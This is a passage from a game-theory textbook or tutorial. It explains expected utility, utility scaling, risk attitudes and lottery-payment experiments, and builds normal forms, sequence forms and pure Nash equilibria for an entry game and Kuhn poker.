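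A player's ranking of the endings has to reflect that player's own preferences. Bonanno's (2015) textbook illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants each choose Split or Steal. If both split, they get $50,000 each. If only one steals, that contestant gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. Concluding that stealing is the rational choice assumes that contestants care only about their own winnings, but a fair-minded contestant might like the even split best.

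In the entry game, a ranking of the endings is enough to determine the incumbent's decisions, because nothing happens after them. It shares when demand is High as long as it prefers the ending with payoff 5 to the one with payoff 3. A ranking isn't enough for the entrant, because it decides before the chance move. Suppose we lower its best payoff from 6 to 3. The order of the endings stays the same, since 3 is still more than 2, 1 and −2. But if the incumbent plays SF, the average payoff from In falls from 2 to 0.5, while Out still gives 1, so the entrant's better choice changes from In to Out.

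### The expected utility theorem

When does it make sense to rank lotteries by averages? Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this with a set of conditions on a player's preferences, now known as axioms. Textbooks usually list four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the player prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a player who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
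- Continuity: if the player prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the player prefers A to B, they also prefer a mixture of A with any third lottery C to the same mixture of B with C.

To see the idea behind independence, suppose a coin toss leads to C on tails and to either A or B on heads, whichever the player chose in advance. The choice matters only after heads, so a player who prefers A to B should choose A. In experiments, many people violate this axiom.

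The axioms also assume that the player cares only about the final probability of each ending, not about whether one draw or several produced it. Economists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries.

The theorem states that if a player's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can give each ending z a number u(z) such that the player prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher average u.

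The proof is short when there are finitely many endings. Let b be the player's best ending and w the worst, and suppose the player prefers b to w. By continuity, for every ending z there is a probability, which we call u(z), such that z is exactly as good as getting b with probability u(z) and w otherwise. Now take any lottery that gives each ending z with probability p(z). By independence, we can replace each ending with its equivalent mixture of b and w, and the player will like the result just as much. Only b and w are left, and the total probability of b is

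Σ_z p(z) · u(z).

Independence also implies that the player prefers a higher chance of b, so the player ranks lotteries by this sum, the expected utility.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a utility function as a model of choice behaviour. Someone who meets the conditions chooses as if they were maximising average utility, but doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic.

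### What a change of scale leaves alone

In the proof, the worst ending has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, but any two numbers work if the best ending gets the larger one. If we replace u with v = αu + β, where α is positive, every lottery's average utility changes from U to αU + β, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

No other kind of change works. Suppose v also represents the player's preferences. Since z is as good as the mixture of b and w with probability u(z), v must give them the same value:

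v(z) = u(z) · v(b) + (1 − u(z)) · v(w) = v(w) + [v(b) − v(w)] · u(z).

This has the form αu + β, with α = v(b) − v(w) > 0. The player's preferences therefore determine utility up to a positive linear change, that is, up to the choice of zero point and unit.

α and β can differ between players. The table below shows the entry game rescaled so that each firm's utilities run from 0 to 1, by adding 2 to the entrant's payoffs and dividing by 8, and by subtracting 1 from the incumbent's and dividing by 7.

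| Ending | Entrant | Rescaled | Incumbent | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 1 | 3/8 | 8 | 1 |
| In, High, Share | 6 | 1 | 5 | 4/7 |
| In, High, Fight | −2 | 0 | 3 | 2/7 |
| In, Low, Share | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| In, Low, Fight | −2 | 0 | 2 | 1/7 |

Both versions describe the same game, so we can't compare or add utilities across players. The incumbent's 8 for Out doesn't mean that it enjoys a monopoly more than the entrant would enjoy a payoff of 6. The bargain in which the entrant paid the incumbent not to fight made sense only because we treated the payoffs there as money.

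Ratios of utility differences do have a meaning. For the entrant, sharing a market with High demand is 5 units better than staying out, and staying out is 3 units better than a fight. On the new scale, these differences are 5/8 and 3/8, so their ratio is still 5 to 3.

A modeller must apply the same change to all of a player's endings. If we doubled the entrant's payoffs only where demand is Low, a fight there would give −4. The average payoff from entering against SF would fall to (6 − 4)/2 = 1, and the entrant would no longer prefer In to Out.

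### The expected utility of a profile

We can now combine the utilities with the outcome distribution. Player i's expected utility from a profile s is

U_i(s) = Σ_z p_s(z) · u_i(z),

where p_s(z) comes from the product rule. Under (In, SF), the endings (In, High, Share) and (In, Low, Fight) each have probability 1/2, so

- U_entrant(In, SF) = 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × (−2) = 2
- U_incumbent(In, SF) = 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 2 = 3.5

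On the rescaled payoffs, these become 1/2 and 5/14. The entrant still prefers In, since Out gives it 3/8.

Textbooks use different names for the two functions. Slantchev calls u_i, which applies to single endings, a Bernoulli function, and notes that people sometimes call U_i, which applies to lotteries, a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. Other authors use the von Neumann–Morgenstern name for u_i.

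### Measuring a utility

The proof of the theorem also provides a way of measuring utilities. Roth and Malouf explain it with three alternatives, giving the best a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If a person likes the middle alternative exactly as much as a certain lottery between the best and the worst, its utility is the probability of getting the best in that lottery.

The entrant's best ending is (In, High, Share) and its worst is a fight. To find its utility for Out, we could ask whether it would rather stay out or take a lottery with a 50% chance of the best ending and a 50% chance of the worst. If it prefers the lottery, we lower the chance of the best ending to 25%. If it then prefers to stay out, we try a chance in between, and continue until it is indifferent. An entrant with the payoffs in the table is indifferent when the chance of the best ending is 3/8. For (In, Low,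 Share), that chance is 1/2.

We can check the entrant's answers against each other. If Out has utility 3/8 and (In, Low, Share) has utility 1/2, the entrant should be indifferent between Out and a lottery that gives (In, Low, Share) with probability 3/4 and a fight otherwise, because 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. If it isn't, either it made a mistake in its answers or its preferences violate the axioms.

### Attitudes to risk

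Suppose the entrant's payoffs are sums of money and the incumbent plays SF. A risk-neutral entrant, one that values money at face value, prefers In, which is worth 2 on average, to Out, which is worth 1.

Another entrant might have the utility function u(m) = √(m + 2) for an amount of money m. It ranks the endings in the same order, since more money always means more utility. But it compares

- Out: √(1 + 2) = √3 ≈ 1.73
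- In: 1/2 × √(6 + 2) + 1/2 × √(−2 + 2) = 1/2 × √8 ≈ 1.41

and stays out. Compared with staying out, winning 6 adds only about 1.10 to its utility, while losing 2 takes away 1.73. The money it expects from entering is 2 on average, yet it likes the gamble no better than a certain 0, because √(0 + 2) is also about 1.41. An entrant like this is risk averse, meaning that it prefers the average amount for certain to the gamble itself.

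We have to take the utility of each ending before averaging. If we averaged the money first and then took the utility, we would get √(2 + 2) = 2 for In, which is more than 1.73, and wrongly conclude that this entrant comes in.

A modeller can also count risk aversion twice. Payoffs measured by asking the player about lotteries already include the player's attitude to risk, so taking their square root would be a mistake. If the payoffs are profits from a business plan, the modeller still has to decide how the player feels about risk. Slantchev does this explicitly in a card game with stakes of a dollar or two, by assuming that utility is linear in money. That assumption is reasonable for small sums but harder to defend for a small firm that a price war could bankrupt.

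### Estimates of the probabilities

The probability of High demand matters as much as the payoffs. If the entrant thinks it is p, and values money at face value, entering against SF is worth

6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2.

This is more than 1, the payoff from Out, only if p is above 3/8. The threshold equals the entrant's utility for Out on the scale from 0 to 1 because, against SF, the entrant gets its best ending when demand is High and its worst when demand is Low. Choosing In is therefore the same kind of lottery as the one used to measure that utility.

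The threshold depends on the attitude to risk. The table adds a risk-seeking entrant, whose utility is the square of (money + 2):

| Utility of money m | Out | In against SF, if p = 1/2 | In is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (m + 2)² | 9 | 32 | 0.14 |
| m | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| √(m + 2) | 1.73 | 1.41 | 0.61 |

The two firms may also disagree about p. Suppose the entrant thinks High demand has probability 1/2 and the incumbent thinks 1/4. The modeller should first ask why. If one firm has seen a market survey and the other hasn't, the modeller can add a chance move for the survey's result and use a single set of probabilities for the whole game.

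Different information does not always explain the disagreement. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. So if two firms have different estimates and those estimates are common knowledge, the firms must have started from different probabilities.

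In that case we can calculate each player's expected utility using that player's own probabilities. The entrant still values (In, SF) at 2, but the incumbent now values it at 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.75. The definition of Nash equilibrium still applies, because each player compares only their own expected utilities.

The modeller also has to specify what the firms know about each other's estimates. An incumbent that estimated p = 1/4 and assumed the entrant did too would expect it to stay out, because entering against SF would be worth 8 × 1/4 − 2 = 0. But the entrant's own estimate is 1/2, so it enters. An outside analyst, whose estimate might be 0.7, should use the entrant's 1/2 to predict whether it enters, but 0.7 to predict what happens next, so that a fight follows entry with probability 0.3.

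Players who disagree about the probabilities may also want to bet with each other. If the incumbent agreed to pay the entrant 5 when demand is High, and the entrant agreed to pay the incumbent 3 when it is Low, the entrant would expect to gain 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 3 = 1, and the incumbent would expect to gain 3/4 × 3 − 1/4 × 5 = 1. Both would want the bet, even though they can't both be right about the odds. A model that gives players different probabilities but leaves out betting therefore needs a reason why they don't bet.

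If nobody knows the probability, knowing which side of the threshold it falls on is often enough. A risk-neutral entrant facing SF enters whether it thinks p is 0.45 or 0.9.

### Paying people in chances of a prize

Experimenters can pay subjects money but can't observe their utilities. Roth and Malouf describe how this complicated tests of John Nash's theory of bargaining. Under that theory, two rational bargainers choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains in utility. Changing the scale of one bargainer's utility doesn't affect the choice.

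In 1975, Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips, each worth one cent to one student and two cents to the other. If utility is the same as money, the students should take 30 chips each, for 30 and 60 cents. All ten pairs instead gave 40 chips to the student who got one cent per chip and 20 to the other, for 40 cents each. This could mean that the theory is wrong, or that the students' utilities were not the same as the money they received.

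To remove that doubt, Roth and Malouf designed an experiment in 1979 in which players bargained over lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its owner a 1% chance of a fixed money prize. If we set the utility of winning the prize at 1 and of winning nothing at 0, a player with a chance q of the prize has expected utility

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

whatever their attitude to risk. Maximising expected utility then means maximising the number of tickets.

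The same method would work for an experiment on the entry game. To make a subject behave like the risk-neutral entrant, the experimenter could turn the rescaled payoffs into chances of winning $20: 37.5% for Out, 100% for sharing with High demand, 50% for sharing with Low demand, and nothing for a fight. Against SF, entering gives a 50% chance of the prize, so even a very cautious subject should enter. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008) explain in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences* that experimenters can produce any attitude to risk by changing the conversion. If the chance of winning were √((m + 2)/8) instead, Out would give a 61% chance and entering against SF would still give 50%, so the subject should stay out.

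Roth and Malouf's subjects bargained anonymously through computer terminals. Each played four games against different opponents, and a pair that couldn't agree got nothing. Some subjects knew both players' prizes, and others knew only their own. The last two columns of the table show the average difference between player 1's percentage of the tickets and player 2's (player 1's minus player 2's).

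| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Most player 2 could get | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Nash's theory implies a difference of zero in every game, and the players who knew only their own prize came close to that. When both knew that the prizes were unequal, the player with the smaller prize tended to get more tickets, which moved the result towards equal expected winnings. Exactly equal expected winnings would have required a difference of 50.

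One explanation is that some players cared about how much the other would win. Their utility then depended on more than their own chance of the prize, so the method had not determined it. Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, prefer the explanation that knowing the prizes changes what players expect their opponents to accept. They point to a later experiment that stated the prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips the opponent could win, but not what the chips were worth, still divided the tickets about equally.

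The method also depends on subjects treating tickets as the theory requires. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1995; journal version 1999) tested this without any bargaining in *Money does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*. Subjects chose between lotteries and put a value on them, and one group was paid in tickets and the other in money. The ticket group departed significantly further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when subjects had easy access to each lottery's average payoff and a measure of its spread.

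That result all but ended the use of the method for some years, according to Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, who ran a new test with 119 subjects. Each token gave a 1% chance of winning five euros. In one task, a coin toss decided the number of tokens, and subjects chose one of four options:

| Tokens | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
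|---|---|---|---|---|
| After heads | 38 | 52 | 72 | 84 |
| After tails | 38 | 28 | 16 | 0 |
| On average | 38 | 40 | 44 | 42 |

Option 3 gave the best chance of the prize, but only 34% of subjects chose it, and 58% chose a safer option. In another task, with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, 17% chose as a risk-neutral person would. Only 11 of 110 subjects made the risk-neutral choices in both tasks. Earlier subjects in the same laboratory, who had played for money, had made similar choices. Unlike Selten and colleagues, Oechssler and Sofianos found that whether subjects played for tickets or money made no noticeable difference.

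Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, found a significant shift towards risk neutrality in a deliberately simple experiment. Participants' experience may explain some of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues combined data from four-person sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder won and paid their own bid. A risk-neutral bidder should offer three quarters of what the item is worth to them. In auctions for money, people bid more than this, and the excess grew by about 11 cents for each extra dollar of value. In auctions for tickets, it grew by 5 cents among newcomers, by less than 1 cent among people who had already played for tickets, and by 11 cents among those who had already played for money.

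A subject who satisfies the axioms and cares only about their own prize should always prefer more tickets. Those who chose option 1 in Oechssler and Sofianos's experiment therefore either failed to see this or didn't treat the coin toss and the final draw as a single lottery. Experimenters can also reduce the risk itself by paying subjects the average result of many plays or draws. In two experiments that Oechssler and Sofianos cite, subjects paid this way behaved much more as if they were risk neutral.

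Tickets can also help experimenters measure probability estimates. Experimenters often pay people according to how accurate their estimates are, but this gives a risk-averse person a reason to report something closer to 50:50, which makes the payment less variable. In theory, rewarding people with tickets removes that reason. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, showed 126 students a spinning cage of red and white balls and asked them to spread 100 tokens over ten possible ranges for the percentage of red balls. Estimates from the students who earned tickets were about 2 percentage points higher than those from students who earned money, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment shows that tickets did no harm, but it doesn't show that they corrected for risk aversion, because risk aversion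 should barely affect reports on a question with many possible answers, like this one.

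## Building the normal form

The firms' expected utilities from (In, SF), 2 and 3.5, make up one cell of the normal form. To fill the rest, we list every player's pure strategies, work out the outcome distribution for each combination of strategies, and enter the expected utilities. Slantchev credits this procedure to von Neumann and Morgenstern.

### The entry game's table

The entrant has two strategies and the incumbent has four, so the table has eight cells. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent's plan is never used, so the four cells for that strategy all contain 1 for the entrant and 8 for the incumbent.

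If the entrant comes in, each cell is the average of one ending with High demand and one with Low. Since each state of demand has probability 1/2, an ending contributes half its payoff to the average. These are the contributions, with the entrant's first:

| | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 3, 2.5 | −1, 1.5 |
| Low demand | 1, 0.5 | −1, 1 |

To fill a cell, we add one entry from each row. For FS these are Fight after High and Share after Low, which give the entrant −1 + 1 = 0 and the incumbent 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The full table is:

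| | SS | SF | FS | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, 8 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| In | 4, 3 | 2, 3.5 | 0, 2 | −2, 2.5 |

We can check the In row by adding payoffs. SS and FF together use each of the four contributions once, and so do SF and FS, so each player's payoffs must have the same total for both pairs. For the entrant, 4 − 2 = 2 + 0, and for the incumbent, 3 + 2.5 = 3.5 + 2.

When a game has several chance moves, it is safer to write down the outcome distribution for each profile before averaging. In one of Slantchev's card games, player 1 gets a winning or a losing hand with probability 1/2 each. If player 1 folds the losing hand, there is another draw, in which player 1 loses a dollar with probability 3/4 and breaks even otherwise. Suppose player 1 raises with the winning hand and folds the losing one, and player 2 always passes, so player 1 gets a dollar after a raise. Player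 1 then wins a dollar with probability 1/2, loses one with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and breaks even with probability 1/8. These probabilities add up to 1, and player 1's expected payoff in this cell is 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8.

Bohnenblust describes this averaging as the step that removes chance from the game. If a die pays $2 for a 1 or a 2 and $5 for any other number, we can replace the throw with its expected value, $4. The numbers in the table are therefore expected payoffs, which a player may never actually receive. For example, an entrant that comes in against SF gets either 6 or −2, but the cell shows 2.

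It is a mistake, and a common one, to give the incumbent one column for each of its actions (Share and Fight), because the resulting table describes a different game.

### When the incumbent cannot see demand

Suppose the incumbent has to respond to entry before it sees demand, which leaves it with only two plans:

| | Share | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| In | 4, 3 | −2, 2.5 |

These are the SS and FF columns of the larger table.

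The entrant does better when the incumbent can't see demand. An incumbent that sees demand does best after entry by sharing the market when demand is high and fighting when it is low, which gives the incumbent 3.5 on average and the entrant 2. An incumbent that can't see demand has to choose one response for both cases. Sharing gives it 3 on average and fighting gives it 2.5, so it shares, and the entrant gets 4. Without the information, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.5 lower and the entrant's is 2 higher, because the incumbent no longer fights when demand is low.

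The result depends on the probability p of High demand. An uninformed incumbent gets 5p + (1 − p) from sharing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from fighting, so it shares only if p is above 1/3. If p is lower, it fights in both cases, and the entrant gets −2 from coming in. The entrant would get 8p − 2 against an informed incumbent, which is better unless p is 0, so the incumbent's ignorance now hurts the entrant.

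The incumbent's information can also change whether the entrant comes in. With p back at 1/2, suppose that staying out were worth 3 to the entrant instead of 1. The entrant would come in against the uninformed incumbent, since entry would be worth 4, but stay out against the informed one, since entry would be worth only 2. Seeing demand would then raise the incumbent's payoff from 3 to 8.

### Strategies that make no difference

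Some tables contain identical rows or columns. Slantchev calls two strategies of a player payoff-equivalent if, whatever the other players do, every player's expected utility is the same under both, not only that of the player choosing between them. The reduced normal form is the table after merging all payoff-equivalent strategies.

Slantchev takes an example from the game theorist Roger Myerson. Player 1 can choose a, which ends the game with payoffs (6, 0), or b. After b, player 2 chooses x or y, and player 1, without seeing that choice, chooses c, d or e. Player 1 has six strategies, but the three that begin with a all lead to the same ending, so we can merge them into a single strategy, A:

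| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| b, then c | 8, 0 | 0, 8 |
| b, then d | 0, 8 | 8, 0 |
| b, then e | 3, 4 | 7, 0 |

The last row's payoffs are averages because, after e, a fair coin decides whether the players get (6, 0) or the payoffs from d. Player 1 could produce the same averages by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and "b, then d". Slantchev calls the last row's strategy randomly redundant and the table without such strategies the fully reduced normal form, which here has three rows.

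Neither kind of reduction changes the entry game's table. The incumbent's four plans have different payoffs in the In row, and no mixture of three of them gives the same pair of payoffs as the fourth. But if Low demand had probability zero, SS and SF would be payoff-equivalent, and so would FS and FF.

### Kuhn poker

Reduction matters more in Kuhn poker, because player 1 may act twice. Each player puts one dollar into the pot and gets one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Player 1 then checks or bets one dollar.

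- If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold, which gives player 1 the pot, or call by adding a dollar. After a call, the higher card wins.
- If player 1 checks, player 2 can check too, and the higher card wins. Player 2 can also bet a dollar, and player 1 then folds or calls.

Player 1 has six information sets: an opening decision for each of the three cards, and a decision for each card after checking and facing a bet. With two actions at each, player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 plans. Many of them specify how player 1 responds to a bet after opening with a bet, which can't happen. Player 1 therefore has only three distinct options for each card (bet, check and then fold, or check and then call), which reduces the number of plans to 3³ = 27.

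Player 2 also has six information sets, since for each card player 2 may face a check or a bet. The deal and player 1's action determine which one is reached, so player 2's own choices can't rule any out, and all 64 plans remain. The reduced table has 27 × 64 = 1,728 cells, each containing payoffs averaged over the six possible deals.

Suppose player 1 bets only with the King, and otherwise checks and folds if player 2 bets. After a check, player 2 bets only with the King. After a bet, player 2 calls with the Queen or King and folds the Jack. The six deals turn out as follows:

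| Player 1 | Player 2 | Play | Player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | Check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | Both check | 1 |
| Queen | King | Check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | Bet, fold | 1 |
| King | Queen | Bet, call | 2 |

Player 1's payoffs over the six deals total 1 dollar, and each deal has probability 1/6, so player 1 wins 1/6 of a dollar on average and player 2 loses the same amount. Kuhn avoided fractions in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* by entering the totals, so the cell for these two plans contains 1.

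Neighbouring cells show why player 2 might call with the Queen. Against this player 1, calling is a mistake, since folding the Queen would cut the total from 1 to 0. But if player 1 also bets with the Jack, calling with the Queen instead of folding cuts the total from 1 to −1.

Kuhn reduced the table from 1,728 cells to eight rows and four columns. Nobody gains by calling a bet with the Jack or by folding the King, so plans that do either can be removed. Once they are gone, player 1 may as well check at first with the Queen, and player 2 may as well check with it after a check. Unlike merging payoff-equivalent plans, this reduction discards plans that are not copies of the others and could in principle appear in a solution. Kuhn gave further arguments to show that in this game they do not.

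Player 1 loses 1/18 of a dollar per hand on average when both players play optimally, which requires them to randomise. Kuhn found twelve basic optimal mixed strategies for player 1, and every other optimal strategy is a mixture of these. Kuhn then used the tree to work out how often each strategy bets or calls with each card, and found only seven different ways of playing among the twelve. The table has more strategies because different mixtures of whole plans can produce the same betting frequencies.

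### Why the table grows so fast

Each additional information set with two actions can double a player's number of plans, while the tree gains only a few branches. With n levels of demand, the entry game has 3n + 3 histories, but the incumbent has 2ⁿ plans. For thirty levels, the tree has 93 histories and the table has more than two billion cells. Merging equivalent plans doesn't help, because the incumbent moves only once in any play, so none of its actions can rule out a later decision of its own.

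Kuhn poker with thirteen cards instead of three has a tree of only 1,405 histories, but its reduced table has 3¹³ rows and 4¹³ columns, or about 107 trillion cells. *Introduction to Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, 2023) presents this exponential growth as the main objection to solving games through their tables.

### The sequence form

The sequence form avoids the problem by putting probabilities on strings of a player's own actions instead of whole plans. Farina traces it to a 1962 paper by Romanovskii and 1996 work by Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel. The sequence form requires perfect recall, which ensures that exactly one string of a player's own actions leads to each of that player's information sets.

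Take player 1 with the King in Kuhn poker. The possible sequences are "bet", "check", "check, then fold" and "check, then call". Each sequence has a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of the player's own actions in it. If player 1 checks with probability 0.4 and then calls with probability 0.9, the weights are:

- Bet: 0.6
- Check: 0.4
- Check, then fold: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- Check, then call: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

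The weights of "bet" and "check" must add up to 1, and the weights of the two longer sequences must add up to the weight of "check". More generally, the weights of the sequences that continue from an information set must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. Any nonnegative numbers that satisfy these equations describe a way of playing.

The probability of an ending is then the chance probability times player 1's weight times player 2's weight. Suppose player 2 bets with the Jack after a check one time in three. The ending in which player 1 checks the King, player 2 bets the Jack and player 1 calls has probability 1/6 × 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.02. Player 1 wins two dollars there, so this ending adds 0.04 dollars to player 1's average payoff.

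If player 2's weights stay fixed, player 1's average is a sum of player 1's weights, each multiplied by a constant. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising such sums subject to linear equations and inequalities, can therefore solve a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the unknowns were the separate probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the formula would multiply them together, and the problem would be harder to solve.

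Each player in Kuhn poker has 13 sequences, including the empty one for having made no moves yet. A table of these sequences has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, and only the 30 that correspond to endings contain payoffs. In the thirteen-card version, each player has 53 sequences instead of millions of plans.

The probability of calling after a check is the weight of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one, 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. If player 1 always bets with the King, both weights are zero, so the sequence form does not specify how player 1 would answer a bet after checking. The reduced normal form also omits this choice.

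Working with the full table is sometimes feasible despite its size. Farina points out that at least one family of learning algorithms, which adjusts the probabilities of all the plans step by step, can run as if on the full table without writing it out. Each step takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

Computing equilibria can still be slow with the sequence form, especially for more than two players. Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, computed a stricter kind of equilibrium than Nash equilibrium in random three-player games with two actions at each move. When the games went from five moves to eight, the number of endings grew eightfold, while the median running time of their best method grew about 260-fold. That method failed on a fifth of the eight-move games.

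### Different trees with the same table

Several trees can have the same normal form. Frederick Thompson studied which changes to a tree leave its reduced table the same in his 1952 RAND paper, *Equivalence of Games in Extensive Form*. According to the paper, four simple transformations are enough to turn any two equivalent trees into each other. Norman Dalkey published related work in 1953.

If a player can't see the result of a chance move, every cell of the table is the same whether chance moves before or after that player. The draw of demand in the entry game is an example. If the entrant could see the draw before choosing, it would have four plans and the table would have sixteen cells. One of the new plans is to enter only when demand is High. Against SF, this plan would give the entrant 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 1 = 3.5 and the incumbent 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 8 = 6.5.

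When neither firm sees demand, we can move the draw to the end, after the incumbent has chosen, and replace it with its expected payoffs. The resulting tree has no chance moves and three endings: Out with (1, 8), In and Share with (4, 3), and In and Fight with (−2, 2.5). Its table is the same as the one for the uninformed incumbent.

**Combining moves.** If a player makes two decisions in a row and learns nothing in between, we can treat them as one. Suppose an entrant first decides whether to come in, and then whether to open a large or a small shop. We can replace these decisions with a single choice among Out, Large and Small. The two-step tree gives the entrant four plans, but the two that begin with Out are payoff-equivalent, so both trees have the same reduced normal form.

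Suppose we change the tree with three endings so that the incumbent also chooses Share or Fight when the entrant stays out, with payoffs of (1, 8) either way, and can't tell whether the entrant has come in. The incumbent still has two plans, and the normal form is the same table as before, even though the incumbent observes entry in the original tree. Whether the table is enough to analyse a game depends partly on whether this difference matters.

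**Changing what players remember about their own actions.** The player in the previous sections who chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and chooses again has four plans. A player who remembers the first choice has eight, because the second choice can depend on the first. Merging equivalent plans leaves only LL, LR, RL and RR, so the two players have the same reduced table. However, the forgetful player can't get LL and RR with probability 1/2 each by randomising separately at each move, while the other player can.

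This last transformation, called inflation and deflation, is controversial. Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argue that it changes the strategic features of a game. They show that it is unnecessary when players have perfect recall, because two of the other transformations and a modified version of the third can reduce any such finite game to its reduced normal form. de Bruin (1999), in *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence*, covers two additions to Thompson's list that Kohlberg and Mertens proposed in 1986.

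Whether two strategies are equivalent can depend on the payoffs, a point made in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*. When player 1 in Kuhn poker bets, the plan for answering a later bet is irrelevant whatever the stakes. But if sharing and fighting in the entry game gave both firms the same payoffs when demand was Low, SS and SF would be payoff-equivalent, and merging them would hide the incumbent's choice there. If the modeller later revised those payoffs, the reduced table would be wrong and would have to be rebuilt from the tree.

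## Finding the pure Nash equilibria

With the expected utilities in a table, we can look for the strategy profiles in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

### The definition

A strategy profile s* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy s_i available to that player,

U_i(s*) ≥ U_i(s_i, s*_−i),

where s*_−i stands for the strategies of everyone except i. A strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility against the others' strategies is a best reply to them. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. The inequality allows ties, so a player may have other strategies that would do equally well.

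In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) wrote that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the most possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium point is a combination that counters itself. The definition uses only the numbers in the table, so it works whether a number is the payoff of an outcome that is sure to happen or an average over chance moves.

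### Marking best replies

To find the pure equilibria of a two-player table, we mark the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row. If there is a tie, we mark all the tied payoffs. A cell with both payoffs marked is an equilibrium. In the entry game, with the marked payoffs in bold:

| | SS | SF | FS | FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 1, **8** | 1, **8** | **1**, **8** | **1**, **8** |
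| In | **4**, 3 | **2**, **3.5** | 0, 2 | −2, 2.5 |

The pure equilibria are (In, SF), (Out, FS) and (Out, FF).

Someone who marked only the first of the tied 8s in the top row would miss both equilibria in which the entrant stays out. An equilibrium should be reported as a pair of strategies, such as (Out, FS), rather than as "Out" or "1, 8". Out forms an equilibrium with FS and with FF but not with SS or SF, even though all four cells contain the same payoffs.

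The incumbent gets 3.5 in one equilibrium and 8 in the other two. Nash noted that this can't happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because each player then gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium.

The equilibria also depend on the probability p of High demand. Entering is worth 2 + 4p to the entrant against SS, 8p − 2 against SF, 2 − 4p against FS, and −2 against FF, while staying out is always worth 1. If p is strictly between 0 and 1, SF is the incumbent's only best reply to In, so no other plan can form an equilibrium with In. Comparing the entrant's payoffs with 1 gives the full list:

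| Probability of High demand | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | (Out, SF), (Out, FF) |
| From 1/4 to 3/8 | (Out, SF), (Out, FS), (Out, FF) |
| Above 3/8 | (In, SF), (Out, FS), (Out, FF) |

At exactly 3/8 the entrant is indifferent when it faces SF, and (In, SF) is an equilibrium too.

If the incumbent can't see demand, the equilibria at p = 1/2 are (In, Share) and (Out, Fight). A modeller who gave an incumbent that can see demand only one column for each action would find these two equilibria instead of the correct three, and would wrongly predict that the incumbent shares the market when demand is Low.

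### Plans the incumbent would not want to carry out

In (Out, FS) and (Out, FF), the entrant stays out because of what the incumbent plans to do after entry. Since entry never happens, the plan does not reduce the incumbent's payoff.

Now suppose the entrant came in anyway. Under FS, the incumbent would have to fight when demand is High and share when it is Low, and each action is worse for it than the alternative. Under FF, fighting is the better choice when demand is Low, but when demand is High it lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2. The entrant stays out against FF only because the incumbent would fight when demand is High. If the entrant expected it to share in that case, it would face SF and come in.

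The definition of Nash equilibrium does not exclude empty threats, because it compares whole plans before play begins. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, discusses the same problem with nuisance suits, meritless lawsuits brought in the hope of a settlement. Such a suit is worth bringing only if the plaintiff's threat to go to trial is credible. Subgame perfection removes the equilibria that depend on empty threats.

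An equilibrium in which the entrant stays out need not involve an empty threat. If p is below 3/8, (Out, SF) is an equilibrium, and the incumbent would want to play SF after entry.

### When a pure equilibrium must exist

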